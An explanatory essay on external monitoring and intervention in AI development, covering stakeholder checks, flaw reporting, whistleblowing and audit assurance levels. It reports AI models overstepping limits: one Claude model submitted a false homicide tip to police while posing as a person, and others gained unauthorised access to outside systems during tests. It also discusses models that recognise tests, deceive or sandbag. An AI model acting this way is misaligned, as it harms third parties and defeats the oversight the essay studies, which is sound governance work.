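# Outside monitoring and intervention as requirements for trustworthy AI development

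## Why the development process needs outside checks

Outside monitoring and intervention let people who do not work for an AI developer check how it builds its systems and act on what they find. In external monitoring, outsiders or people working on their behalf examine the developer's systems, records or practices. Intervenability here means that outsiders can, in practice, change, pause or stop the development or release of an AI system. Both are process requirements, meaning they apply to how a developer works rather than to properties of the finished system, such as accuracy.

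The case for outside checks starts from an imbalance of influence over AI development. *From Trustworthy Principles to a Trustworthy Development Process* (Hohma and Lütge, 2023) divides development into four stages and examines who can influence each one: understanding the problem and drafting a solution, collecting and handling data, building and testing the model, and deploying and monitoring it. The company that builds the system has a say throughout. The "user", meaning the organisation that operates the system, sets requirements at the start and works with the developer again at deployment. Lawmakers and academics can supply rules, standards and research, but the developer's staff put them into practice. AI strongly affects society at large, which has the most passive role and usually needs civil society groups to press its demands on industry and government.

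When a company screens job applications with purchased software, the applicants have no part in choosing the training data or the tests, and often cannot decline the screening. Hohma and Lütge conclude that people in this position have to trust the developer, and that the developer in return has a duty to show them that it deserves their trust.

### From trustworthy products to a trustworthy process

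Guidelines on AI ethics have mostly described what a finished system should be like. The best-known European list, which an expert group of the European Commission published in 2019, has seven requirements: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness and non-discrimination, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. Hohma (2024) points out in the dissertation *Operationalizing AI Governance* that developers often cannot guarantee such properties directly. They can, however, take precautions during development and show that they took them. In an article reprinted in the dissertation, Hohma and Lütge therefore proposed looking beyond the product's trustworthiness and paying more attention to whether people perceive the development process as trustworthy.

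Hohma and Lütge reviewed 155 organisations active in AI ethics to find out what a trustworthy development process would contain. Of these, 45 had published documents on responsible development, and 14 had published something practical enough to use. Hohma and Lütge extracted the duties that these documents place on developers, derived measures for fulfilling each duty, and arranged the measures by stage of development. They also compared the result with European Union law, including the AI Act, which was still a proposal at the time. The resulting catalogue reflects what policy bodies, standards organisations, researchers and campaigners recommend. Their agreement on a measure is a reason to take it seriously, but it isn't evidence that the measure works.

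### Trust, trustworthiness and perceived trustworthiness

The proposal concerns how people perceive a process, so this section distinguishes three terms. Trustworthiness is how much a developer or system deserves to be relied on, whatever people believe. Perceived trustworthiness is how much people think it deserves to be relied on. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on it despite possible harm.

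Suppose a hospital is considering software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. The developer tested the software thoroughly and fixed the faults it found, so the software's trustworthiness is high. The nurses have read that a similar product failed and think the developer is careless, so the software's perceived trustworthiness is low. They still agree to use it, which is a reluctant form of trust, because the ward is short of staff and they see no better option. Hohma and Lütge likewise treat trust as a psychological state in the person who trusts, which a developer can influence but not control.

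Trust in an AI system is calibrated when it matches the system's trustworthiness. According to Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, people who trust a system too little waste effort on checking it, and the combined performance of people and machine suffers, while those who trust it too much endanger equipment and lives.

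Outside checks can affect trustworthiness and perceived trustworthiness separately. An audit that leads a developer to repair a fault raises trustworthiness even if the public never hears of it. A certification label, a public mark that a system or developer has passed a stated check, may raise perceived trustworthiness without changing the system. If the check was weak, the label makes trust less calibrated.

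### The five characteristics

Hohma and Lütge drew on older research about trustworthy software development to identify five characteristics that make a process look trustworthy. The idea common to all five is that people feel less uncertain about a process when it is predictable and someone can control it.

Transparency means the developer explains its steps clearly enough for a wide audience to follow them and judge whether they suit their purpose. Reliability and consistency mean the developer follows a reasonable, standardised plan and does not make arbitrary decisions. Mandatory steps help by assuring people of a minimum standard, and a basis in law adds legitimacy. Objectivity means staff carry out each step neutrally, without adapting it to the outcome they prefer. Accountability means responsibility for every step is clear, so that an investigator can trace a malfunction back to a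 duty during development.

The remaining characteristic is auditability and intervenability, which Hohma and Lütge describe as "monitoring, checks, and options for intervention from external stakeholders". A company can achieve the other characteristics on its own by publishing its steps, sticking to a plan, treating data evenly and assigning responsibilities, but it needs outsiders for this one.

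Hohma and Lütge say that enabling outside monitoring and control is crucial and can raise the perceived trustworthiness of a process. They define auditing as taking records of decisions, systems and processes and examining whether they agree with stated principles, regulations, norms, metrics or benchmarks. Aerospace and finance use such checks routinely. Hohma and Lütge add that an audit of responsible AI has to cover the steps a developer took as well as the properties of the resulting system.

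They offer no comparable definition of intervention, and they don't specify who may intervene, at which stage, on what grounds, or how fast the developer must comply. Their catalogue of measures does include ways for the public to intervene: choosing or avoiding a digital service, correcting false information, challenging and changing unfair systems, obtaining a final decision from a human, and bounty programmes for reports of bias and safety bugs. Most of these apply to systems already in use. For the development stage, the catalogue lists feedback channels and consultation with affected people, which let outsiders object but not halt anything. Anyone who wants to put the characteristic into practice has to work out who can intervene and on what terms.

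The definition also mentions only outsiders, and Hohma and Lütge never compare them with a developer's own staff. In the catalogue, they say a developer should give access for internal or external auditing and set up an internal or external body to oversee ethics. When they write that audits look promising for AI, they cite a 2020 paper by Raji and colleagues that, according to its title, presents a framework for internal auditing. They cite nothing for the statement that outside monitoring raises perceived trustworthiness. Hohma and Lütge thus give a reason for wanting outside checks but leave open whether these achieve more than internal ones.

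### An untested rule of thumb

Hohma and Lütge use the five characteristics to derive a rule of thumb for choosing among measures. The more closely a measure supports the characteristics, the more it can improve perceived trustworthiness. By this rule, giving an outside body access to test records should improve perceived trustworthiness more than issuing a general code of conduct, because access directly supports auditability, while a code may not support any of the five very closely.

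They present the rule as a first step and did not test it. Their study analysed documents and did not ask participants to compare processes, and they say the analysis cannot show whether the measures will increase trust. The empirical work they mention includes a survey on contact-tracing apps, which linked fairness and individuality to user satisfaction, and a review of research on algorithm aversion (people's reluctance to use algorithms), which suggested that keeping a human in the loop can reduce it. Neither concerned outside checks on a developer, but other researchers have run experiments on how such checks affect trust.

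The rule also makes it hard to judge whether a check suffices, because it ranks measures by their effect on perception. A shallow audit with good publicity could rank as high as a thorough one. Hohma and Lütge doubt whether following every step in their process is enough to produce a trustworthy system, and they find some steps so vague that each company could interpret them differently.

### Internal and external control

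An internal control is a check that the developer itself designs, staffs and oversees, such as a company safety team that tests a model before release and reports to the company's managers. External monitoring is the work of outside stakeholders, or of people acting for them. An outside stakeholder has an interest in the AI system and is not under the developer's authority. A data protection authority that inspects the training records is one example.

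Many real arrangements combine features of internal and outside checks. A hired auditor works for another firm, but the developer may choose the auditor, set the scope, pay the fee and decide whether anyone else reads the report. Such an audit serves the developer's management and is close to an internal control. If a law requires the audit and the auditor reports to a regulator, the same firm may run the same tests on behalf of outsiders.

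A committee of the developer's board can overrule the managers who built a system. It is still an internal control, even if none of its members holds another post at the company, because it is part of the company's governance and is not accountable to the people the system affects.

A trust that elects some of the developer's directors is harder to classify as an internal or external check. If the trustees take no orders from the company, they are outside its authority and can intervene by replacing directors. This is slow and indirect because it changes who makes decisions and does not directly affect any particular model or release. The trustees may also know only what the company tells them, in which case the power to intervene is external but the monitoring is internal. Assessors will learn more about such an arrangement by asking who appoints the checkers, who decides what they see,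 who receives their findings and who can act on them than by looking for a single label.

### Where the word "intervenability" comes from

"Intervenability" translates *Intervenierbarkeit*, a term from German data protection. Data security specialists had long worked with three protection goals: availability, integrity and confidentiality. According to *Die Neuen Schutzziele* (Rost, 2010), data protection specialists developed three more from summer 2009: transparency, intervenability and unlinkability, which means that nobody can easily use data for a purpose other than the declared one. Rost, who worked at the data protection authority of the state of Schleswig-Holstein, argued that information technology gives organisations the upper hand over their customers, citizens and patients, an imbalance much like the one Hohma and Lütge later described.

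Under Rost's definition, an organisation should design its procedures so that the individuals whose data it handles can effectively exercise their rights, for instance to see, correct, block or delete the data. Auditability also had German forerunners. Rost noted that seven state laws already required organisations to be able to establish who had processed which personal data, when and how, and he treated this as a form of transparency. He also listed internal and external control of the processing among the basic rules of data protection.

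*Privacy by Design and the New Protection Goals* (Rost and Bock, 2011) presented the six goals as universally applicable. *The Art of Intervenability for Privacy Engineering* (Hansen, 2015) included a wider range of people who might intervene. Hansen, then deputy privacy commissioner in Schleswig-Holstein, defined intervenability as the property that intervention is possible in all ongoing or planned data processing relevant to privacy, whether by the individual, the organisation in charge of the processing or the supervisory authority. Hansen connected this goal with multilateral security, which considers all parties' interests and seeks to minimise the trust they need to place in one another. Hohma and Lütge, by contrast, want to foster trust.

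The DSK, the conference of Germany's independent federal and state data protection authorities, then took up the protection goals. DSK's *SDM Handbuch* (2015) contains an early version of its Standard Data Protection Model, and Rost led the subgroup that edited it. In a position paper on AI, DSK (2019) demanded ways to intervene in an AI system's processing, up to stopping it, but said that only authorised people may order a stop.

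DSK's *Orientierungshilfe zu empfohlenen technischen und organisatorischen Maßnahmen* (2025) recommends that AI developers prepare from the design phase to carry out official orders and individuals' requests concerning the training data and, where applicable, the models. To comply with a deletion order, a developer must be able to find the data and alter or retrain the model. The guidance recommends favoring models that can be retrained quickly after a deletion request, provided they perform well enough. It also recommends that developers who must tell people they have collected their data wait a reasonable time before training, so that those people can exercise their rights.

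Hohma and Lütge use the word even more broadly, for outsiders' options to intervene in AI development whether or not personal data are involved. They cite none of these German works, so the shared vocabulary doesn't show that they took the word from there. Herrmann uses it more narrowly, for the ability of people working with an AI system to change its behaviour temporarily, and sorts such interventions by the mental effort they take. After such an intervention the system resumes normal operation, whereas an outsider who blocks a release or has a model retrained wants a more lasting change.

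### Why monitoring and intervention need each other

Herrmann argues that the powers of review and intervention are inseparable, and gives the example of a car that parks itself while its driver watches. The driver sees a group of small children approaching and stops the car until they have passed. To do this, the driver needs both a view of the street, to know when to stop the car, and a way to stop it.

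Supervision of organisations can fail because the supervisor cannot see what they are doing. An official quoted by Rost said the data protection authority of North Rhine-Westphalia had the equivalent of two to two and a half staff to check how employers monitored their employees. They were responsible for 700,000 companies and all the state's public authorities, so a company could expect roughly one inspection in 1,000 years. The authority could use its power to issue orders only where it knew of a problem.

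Monitoring alone is still useful, because a monitor without formal powers can go to someone who has them. Hansen counts complaints, court cases and the press among the ways to intervene, and so wants engineers to provide all parties with evidence. Hansen also observes that a lack of transparency may itself be grounds for intervening. For example, an authority that cannot see how a developer tested a model could delay the release until it can. Both routes are cruder than having the power to both monitor and intervene, because a monitor who relies on publicity has to wait for someone else to respond, and an authority that halts a project it cannot inspect may delay sound work as well as faulty work.

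## Deciding who needs which check, and at what stage

The first step in setting up outside checks is to list the outside stakeholders and write down what each must be able to see and do, and at what stage. A developer can keep a general promise of "external oversight" by hiring one friendly auditor, but a list this specific is harder to satisfy that way. An assessor can also use the list to find groups that have no check.

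### Who belongs on the list

Affected people are those whom a system's output or actions reach, whether or not they use it. They need to know that an AI system was involved, what it did and whom to contact, but they seldom need to see source code. They must also be able to correct wrong information about themselves and have a person reconsider a decision.

Organisations that deploy the system, such as an employer that buys screening software, need test results from conditions like their own, a list of known faults and notice of changes. They must be able to refuse delivery, suspend use or go back to an earlier version. They can't stand in for the people the system affects, because their interests differ. An employer may accept software that rejects some good applicants if it saves time.

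Independent researchers need to test the system itself and to publish what they find without legal risk. Civil society groups, such as trade unions and digital rights organisations, work mainly with summaries of tests, complaints and incidents. They need standing to complain on behalf of many people who would not complain alone.

Regulators need access to the developer's records and the power to order changes. Insurers pay for some of the losses, so they can ask for test results and incident history before they set a price, and can refuse cover until the developer fixes a problem. But they have no financial reason to look for harms that never lead to a claim, such as an unfair rejection that the applicant never learns about.

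Employees who disclose information to outsiders work under the developer's authority, so they are not outside stakeholders. They belong on the list because they can tell outsiders about things no outsider has thought to ask about. They already have the information but need a protected way to pass it to someone who can act on it. Auditors have no separate entry because they check on behalf of one of these groups and need whatever access it takes to answer that group's questions.

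### An affected outsider: the Philadelphia police

Some affected people have no connection with the developer. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect information from the public.

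Posing as a member of the public, the model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near a street listed on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page described no suspect. The model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone.

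Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. The police found the tip in the site's records only after that. It had been marked as spam and had never reached investigators. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) quotes a police department statement that called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

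The police had the tip but did not know that a machine had written it, and Anthropic took ten weeks to notice what was in the transcript it held. A complaint procedure would not have helped, because the police did not know they had anything to complain about.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports minimal real-world impact from the cases the company has found of this and related kinds. The police say their own safeguards limited the harm in this case. An organisation with weaker safeguards might have acted on the tip.

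An outsider in this position needs prompt notice, including the time and text of the submission, and a contact at the developer who can halt the test. It would also help if test traffic carried a mark that website operators could recognise. The police could call for better safeguards, but Anthropic decided what they would be. It stopped the testing process when it found the tip, added a validation step, and has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

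Anthropic also briefed the White House on the cases involving government websites and notified each agency. Its report did not name the organisations, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The Philadelphia police chose to publish their own account before the report came out. Keeping names confidential protects the organisations, but it gives operators of similar sites less information to use when they check their own records.

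### A hiring system, stage by stage

A table can list Hohma and Lütge's four stages of development as columns and the stakeholders as rows. To fill in the cells, it helps to ask whom a decision at each stage could harm and who could still change it with reasonable effort.

Suppose a company builds software to rank job applications and sells it to a large employer. A dash means the group needs no check of its own at that stage.

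| | Problem definition | Data | Model building | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Applicants** | Comment on the selection criteria | Learn what personal data the software uses; correct their own | – | Know that software ranked them; get a reason; appeal to a person |
| **Employer** | Set the criteria; decide whether to automate at all | Compare the training data with its own applicants | See error rates by group; refuse delivery | Track outcomes; suspend the software |
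| **Researchers** | – | Read a description of the data | Submit test applications | Study outcomes; publish |
| **Unions and equality groups** | Object to the purpose or criteria | Point out past discrimination in the records | See test results by group | Complain on behalf of many applicants |
| **Regulator** | See the stated purpose | Inspect the records | Inspect tests; order new ones | Inspect outcomes; order a suspension |
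| **Insurer** | – | – | See test results before setting a price | See claims; make cover depend on repairs |
| **Developer's employees** | Report a concealed purpose | Report unlawful collection | Report suppressed test results | Report ignored complaints |

The first column matters because later checks can leave a harmful goal in place. Suppose the employer asks for software that predicts who will stay for five years. The model may learn to rank people with employment gaps lower, which would hurt many parents and people who have been ill. The software then passes the developer's test of how well it predicts length of stay. A rejected applicant may win an appeal, but that changes only one decision and leaves the five-year goal in place. An objection at the first stage could have changed the goal before anyone built the software.

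### A frontier model, stage by stage

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its developer sells access to thousands of companies, which use it for purposes the developer may not have foreseen.

| | Problem definition | Data | Model building | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Affected people** | Take part through representatives | Find out whether their data are included; request removal | Get prompt notice if a test reaches them; have a contact who can halt it | Report harm without knowing which model caused it |
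| **Companies using the model** | Describe planned uses | Know the main sources and gaps | See tests relevant to their use | Get notice of changes; keep an earlier version |
| **Researchers** | Propose dangers to test for | Check whether test questions leaked into the data | Test before release, while results can still affect it | Test released versions with legal protection; publish |
| **Civil society groups** | Comment on which risks the developer accepts | Raise objections from groups whose data it uses | See summaries of tests and incidents | Collect reports across many products |
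| **Regulator** | Learn of plans for the most capable models | Inspect the records | See dangerous results; delay release | Receive incident reports; restrict or withdraw the model |
| **Insurer** | – | – | See security measures and past incidents | Limit cover for failures that hit many customers at once |
| **Developer's employees** | Report abandoned safety commitments | Report unlawful collection | Report results withheld from reviewers | Report concealed incidents |

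The tables differ most in the row for affected people. A hiring system has a known purpose, so its developer can find likely applicants and ask them about the criteria. Nobody can list in advance everyone a frontier model will affect, so at the first stage the public can take part only through representatives. Later, the public relies more on notice and reporting.

A frontier model also needs closer outside attention while it is being built. Hiring software does little harm until an employer uses it, but a frontier model that can browse websites and run code may harm outsiders while the developer is still testing it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a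 configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

Anthropic found three of these cases by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluator, staff noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts. That set contained the fourth case, from January 2026, so the company identified it at least six months after it happened. Anthropic then extended the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Anthropic, not METR, discovered the fourth case, but it did so because it had to give an outsider complete records. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but it supports giving outside reviewers access to test records before release.

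Hiring software and frontier models also differ in who can stop them. An employer can protect all its applicants by suspending its hiring software. But when a company stops using a frontier model, it protects only its own customers, because the model still runs in thousands of other products. Only the developer or a regulator can halt it everywhere.

Many hiring systems run on somebody else's general-purpose model, so both tables apply to them. The model's developer may never have considered job applicants, and the hiring company may have no access to the model's training records. Each can assume that the other has checked for discrimination, so the contract between them should specify who does.

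### How late outsiders take part at present

Current practice is far from what either table describes. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared what guidance documents recommend with what companies do. They analysed 56 documents from 29 organisations outside the private sector, surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them. Most survey questions were about one system the participant had worked on, so the answers describe what participants had experienced more than what they thought should happen.

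Of the 29 organisations, 26 recommended involving stakeholders to rebalance decision-making power, and 15 wanted to enable public scrutiny and monitoring. The practitioners, by contrast, most often involved stakeholders to understand their needs (58%) or concerns (52%) or to make the product easier to use (48%). Only 11% wanted to give affected people agency, and 14% wanted to increase public trust.

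Typical end users took part in 58% of cases and domain experts in 23%. While 32% of participants said their system affected people who did not use it, only 11% had involved any such people. For the general public, the figures were 28% and 4%, so at least 24% of participants were working on a system that they knew affected the public but had not involved the public. Kallina and colleagues found that developers were not significantly more likely to involve a group when they expected their system to affect it.

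Outsiders mostly became involved after the main decisions had been made. The most common methods were trying out prototypes (42%) and usability testing (41%), which both require something already built. Eight of the ten interviewees said most outside involvement happened at later stages. None had set a system's objectives with its intended users or other affected people, and nearly all said that management or a customer's management had imposed the objective. Only three used outside input to check whether the objective was worth pursuing.

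The sample was mostly male and based in the UK, and 99 of the 130 participants came from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. The invitation mentioned stakeholder involvement, so it may have attracted people who care about the subject, in which case ordinary practice is probably worse than participants reported. The study did not measure whether early involvement leads to better systems.

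An assessor can apply these findings by asking a developer when it first consulted outsiders and which decision changed as a result. If the first consultation was a prototype test, outsiders could influence buttons and wording but probably not the system's purpose. Legal duties may lead developers to consult earlier. Only 28% of survey participants named legal requirements as a motive, but those who did ranked them second in importance. Kallina and colleagues suggest requiring an impact assessment at the start, in which the developer reports how it agreed on the objective with affected communities.

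### Complaint and appeal

Most people affected by an AI system will never sit on a panel or inspect a record, but they can complain that the system has done harm or appeal to have a particular decision changed.

A rejected job applicant can use an appeal only if the employer discloses that software took part and gives a reason specific enough to dispute. An applicant told "we found no forklift licence" can show that they have one, but "your profile was not the best match" gives them nothing to correct. Whoever hears the appeal must have the authority to reverse the decision, and must decide before the employer fills the job. Applicants also need a way to complain to someone outside the company. Access Now, a digital rights group that Kallina and colleagues quote, wants affected people and their representatives to be able to trigger investigations by enforcement bodies.

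A failing complaint channel usually receives few complaints, which is easy to mistake for satisfaction. Suppose the software rejects 1,000 applicants, and a reviewer checks a random sample of 100 rejections and finds five wrong. About 50 of the 1,000 rejections are then likely to be wrong. If only two people appealed, most of those with a good case either didn't know about the channel or didn't think it worth using. Another warning sign is a steady flow of successful appeals on the same ground, which means the employer is correcting individual decisions but the developer isn't fixing the software.

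### Flaw reporting and legal protection for researchers

Researchers often find faults in AI systems without the developers' permission. In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Almost a year later, few had done so, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and the terms of service of leading companies prohibited research on safety and trustworthiness. Researchers who broke the terms risked losing their accounts or being sued.

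*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that AI developers offer a legal safe harbor, which is a commitment not to sue people who red team their systems (attack them to find weaknesses) for research. Protection would depend on how researchers behave, not who they are, so a student could qualify as well as a famous laboratory. The commitment would cover only civil claims, and a researcher who gets an image generator to produce illegal pictures may still commit a crime. The paper therefore recommends that governments provide guidance and, where appropriate, safe harbors of their own.

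Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* summarises a paper that reviewed seven major developers and found that none offered outside researchers comprehensive protection. It adds that AI companies often suspend researchers who report flaws. US copyright law adds to researchers' uncertainty. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that, in the Copyright Office's view, the law's ban on bypassing digital locks does not apply to some common research techniques. However, the office granted no exemption, and other techniques may still be illegal.

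Companies have since begun to offer protection themselves. HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other organisations, introduced a standard commitment for AI research in January 2026. Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026) reports that organisations that adopt it agree not to take legal action against good-faith researchers, to exempt them from some terms of service and to support them if others sue. The commitment covers only systems that the organisation owns or controls, so a researcher testing a hiring tool that runs on another company's model may need the same assurance from both companies.

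Legislation still leaves a gap in protection for researchers who use AI models as tools in security work. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten US state bills on frontier AI and found that they regulate developers and that none includes a safe harbor for such research.

The range of faults a reporting channel accepts matters as much as legal protection. In March 2026, OpenAI began paying outsiders for reports of safety and abuse risks that do not count as security vulnerabilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* lists hijacked agents and large-scale disallowed actions on OpenAI's website among the eligible problems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, a flaw qualifies only if an attacker could exploit it in an active product to cause material harm, the researcher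 can reproduce it, and there are clear steps for fixing it.

These conditions make reported faults easier to verify and repair, but some faults don't fit them well. An error like the false tip in Philadelphia would be a poor match because there was no attacker and the model was in an internal test. Hiring software that ranks older applicants slightly too low might not qualify either, because the fault appears only across many decisions and may have no simple fix.

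Transluce, an independent evaluator of AI systems, tells developers about security vulnerabilities before publishing them. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* defines these as reproducible faults that could soon lead to concrete harm and have a feasible technical fix. Most problems with a model's behaviour fall into a separate category, and the policy preserves Transluce's freedom to publish research. This freedom matters most for faults without a quick fix, because a developer could otherwise ask for silence indefinitely.

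A flaw-reporting channel is failing if researchers lose their accounts after reporting, or if they publish without telling the developer because they fear the response. Counting rewards won't reveal either problem, so an assessor should also ask how many reports the developer rejected as out of scope and what happened to those reports.

### Whistleblowing

Some failures leave no trace an outsider could find. One person Kallina and colleagues interviewed had identified significant risks for a vulnerable group, but management cared only about the damage to the company's reputation. The same person described pressure to get stakeholders to give the answers management wanted. A researcher testing the finished product would not see the warning or the pressure.

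An employee who knows of such a case needs a recipient outside the company with the technical skill to judge the report and the power to demand the records behind it, because one person's account may be mistaken or incomplete. A hotline answered by another firm is still an internal control if it leads to the company's own lawyers. The employee also needs protection against dismissal and lawsuits, which statutes provide for some reports, and a contract that does not forbid contact with authorities.

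An unused reporting channel is hard to interpret, since staff may have nothing to report or may be afraid to report it. A clearer sign that staff did not trust the channel is that a regulator first learns of serious problems from the press or from people who have already resigned. Assessors can interview former employees and compare their accounts with the reports the channel received.

### Delay and capture

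Broad participation takes time, and well-organised groups can dominate it. Kallina and colleagues accept that developers can rarely involve everyone their systems affect, and they cite earlier research in which practitioners named time and resources as barriers. An industry association can send a lawyer to every meeting, while rejected job applicants usually don't know one another and so struggle to organise. A competitor might also use a consultation to delay a rival's product.

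The delay caused by participation depends on what rights participants have. Thousands of people can have the right to see a summary or make a complaint without holding up a release. A right to halt the release can delay it, and in both tables only a few bodies have that right. A developer can also set a deadline for comments, publish its answers and continue. Acting on consultation takes the least work at the first stage, when changing the objective means rewriting a document rather than retraining a model.

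Narrow participation also risks capture. In the survey, the development team (44%), senior executives (35%) and internal lawyers (35%) most often decided whom to involve. They mainly chose people who could help to sell the product or keep it legal. Excluding organised outside groups would not change how these insiders choose.

A developer can reduce the influence of organised groups by drawing some participants at random from the people affected and paying them for their time. Drawing at random is easier for a hiring system, where past applicants are known, than for a frontier model, where participants would have to be drawn from the whole public. The developer can also publish who took part, who funds them and what they asked for, so that others can spot a group that speaks mainly for itself. Most people can't judge a test for dangerous capabilities, but they can say which risks they would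 accept and for what benefit. In an emergency, such as a test that has reached real websites, whoever has the power to stop it should act first and consult afterwards.

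## Giving monitors access and keeping them independent

Outside monitors, such as regulators, researchers and auditors, can test a claim about a developer only if they see material relevant to it. Other people can rely on the monitors' conclusions only if the developer could not steer them. Anyone who sets up an outside check therefore has to decide what the monitor may see, how long a conclusion stays valid, and who chooses, pays and directs the monitor.

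### What each kind of access can show

Evaluators describe access to an AI model by its depth. With black-box access, a monitor sends the model inputs and reads its outputs. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before answering. White-box access covers the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, and the values it computes while running. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "outside-the-box" for everything else a developer could share, including training data, source code, documents and logs.

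| Access | A claim it can test | A claim it cannot test |
|---|---|---|
| **Public documents** | The developer published a safety report with every release, as it promised | The reports include every unfavourable result |
| **Queries to the model** | The model refuses a given set of requests for help with cyberattacks | No request would get such help |
| **Model internals** | The model failed a test because it lacks the skill, not because it held back | The developer has no other model with weaker safeguards |
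| **Training records** | The recorded training data did not contain the test questions | The model will behave well in situations unlike its training |
| **Governance records** | The safety team approved the release beforehand | The team felt free to refuse |
| **Staff interviews** | Staff know the procedure for reporting a danger | Nobody at the company has concealed a training run |

By querying a model, a monitor can confirm that it is able to write a working attack but can't rule this out, because a better-worded request might succeed after a hundred others have failed. Monitors can reduce this uncertainty by testing a version without safeguards and by training the model further, as an attacker might. Even then, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult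 to ensure that results reveal much beyond the settings tested. Apollo Research (2026), an evaluator that specialises in deception, warns that a model able to deceive and to recognise a test may look harmless during the test and behave differently afterwards.

A monitor with access to a model's internals can look for signs that the model recognised the test or underperformed on purpose. Methods for reading internals are imperfect, so their results are evidence rather than proof. Those results also apply only to the version the monitor examined. Providers sometimes switch to a weaker version when their servers are overloaded, or update a model halfway through an evaluation, so a monitor should confirm that customers get the version it examined.

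Monitors can use training records to work out the most computing a developer could be hiding. Suppose the developer's chips can supply 100 million hours of computing in a quarter, and its logs account for 92 million. Any unrecorded training run on those chips then used at most 8 million hours. The calculation fails if the developer also rents undeclared chips or if the logs are false. Brundage and colleagues consider such accounting technically difficult.

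Interviews can uncover problems that formal records, such as signed approval forms, leave out. At the aircraft maker Boeing, some employees certified parts on behalf of the US aviation regulator. Internal surveys found that 39% perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences for reporting safety concerns.

Staff will speak openly only if they feel safe doing so. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026, and two of them said publicly that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two also wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, monitors are likely to learn less from interviews with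 staff who have this fear.

A finding can also be correct and still mislead. An auditor may examine a developer's best-known product while a riskier model runs inside the company, or may test the product with different settings from the ones customers use. The public product may have strong security while the model's weights are easy to steal, and a stolen copy would run without any of the product's safeguards. A report should therefore list what the monitor did not examine.

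### The four AI Assurance Levels

An assurance level indicates how confident people can be in an audit's conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that develop frontier AI. Because the level describes the audit rather than the company's safety, an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Main access | What the auditor takes on trust | Duration and rough cost | Feasibility as estimated in January 2026 |
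|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1, limited** | Black-box queries to several versions, with safety filters on and off; chain of thought; a few internal documents | Most of the company's statements | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Feasible |
| **AAL-2, moderate** | Gray-box access; samples of training logs; records of computing use and decisions; interviews across departments | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Months; $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
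| **AAL-3, high** | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine any system or decision | The monitoring tools work and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several years; several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| **AAL-4, very high** | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; inspections at short notice by several independently selected teams | Nobody is using an evasion technique unknown to the designers of the checks | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

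Suppose a developer reports that its model cannot plan a serious cyberattack. An AAL-1 auditor runs separate tests on the version the developer supplies. An AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the developer's own tests and confirms that customers use the same model, which could expose carelessness or selective reporting. An AAL-3 auditor can search all the developer's models and training runs for a more dangerous version. AAL-4 adds hardware checks in case the developer has falsified its logs.

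Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, which they define to include systems up to a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They accept that an AAL-1 assessment would not count as an audit by the standards of some other fields. A hospital or insurer that receives an AAL-1 assessment learns something about a particular system but very little about the rest of the company.

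The levels are still a proposal. Brundage and colleagues say there is "very high uncertainty" about the costs, and the feasibility dates for the top two levels assume that significant investment begins soon. Several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain from more demand for audits. Brundage and colleagues also call for research into whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Until someone has measured this, two audits at the same level may not deserve the same confidence.

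### What developers have adopted since

No developer or regulator appears to have adopted the four levels by name. When the proposal launched, The Decoder reported that the lowest level roughly matched existing practice. Miles Brundage launched the nonprofit AVERI alongside the paper. He explains in *The Launch of AVERI* that it plans some pilot audits but does not intend to become the main auditor.

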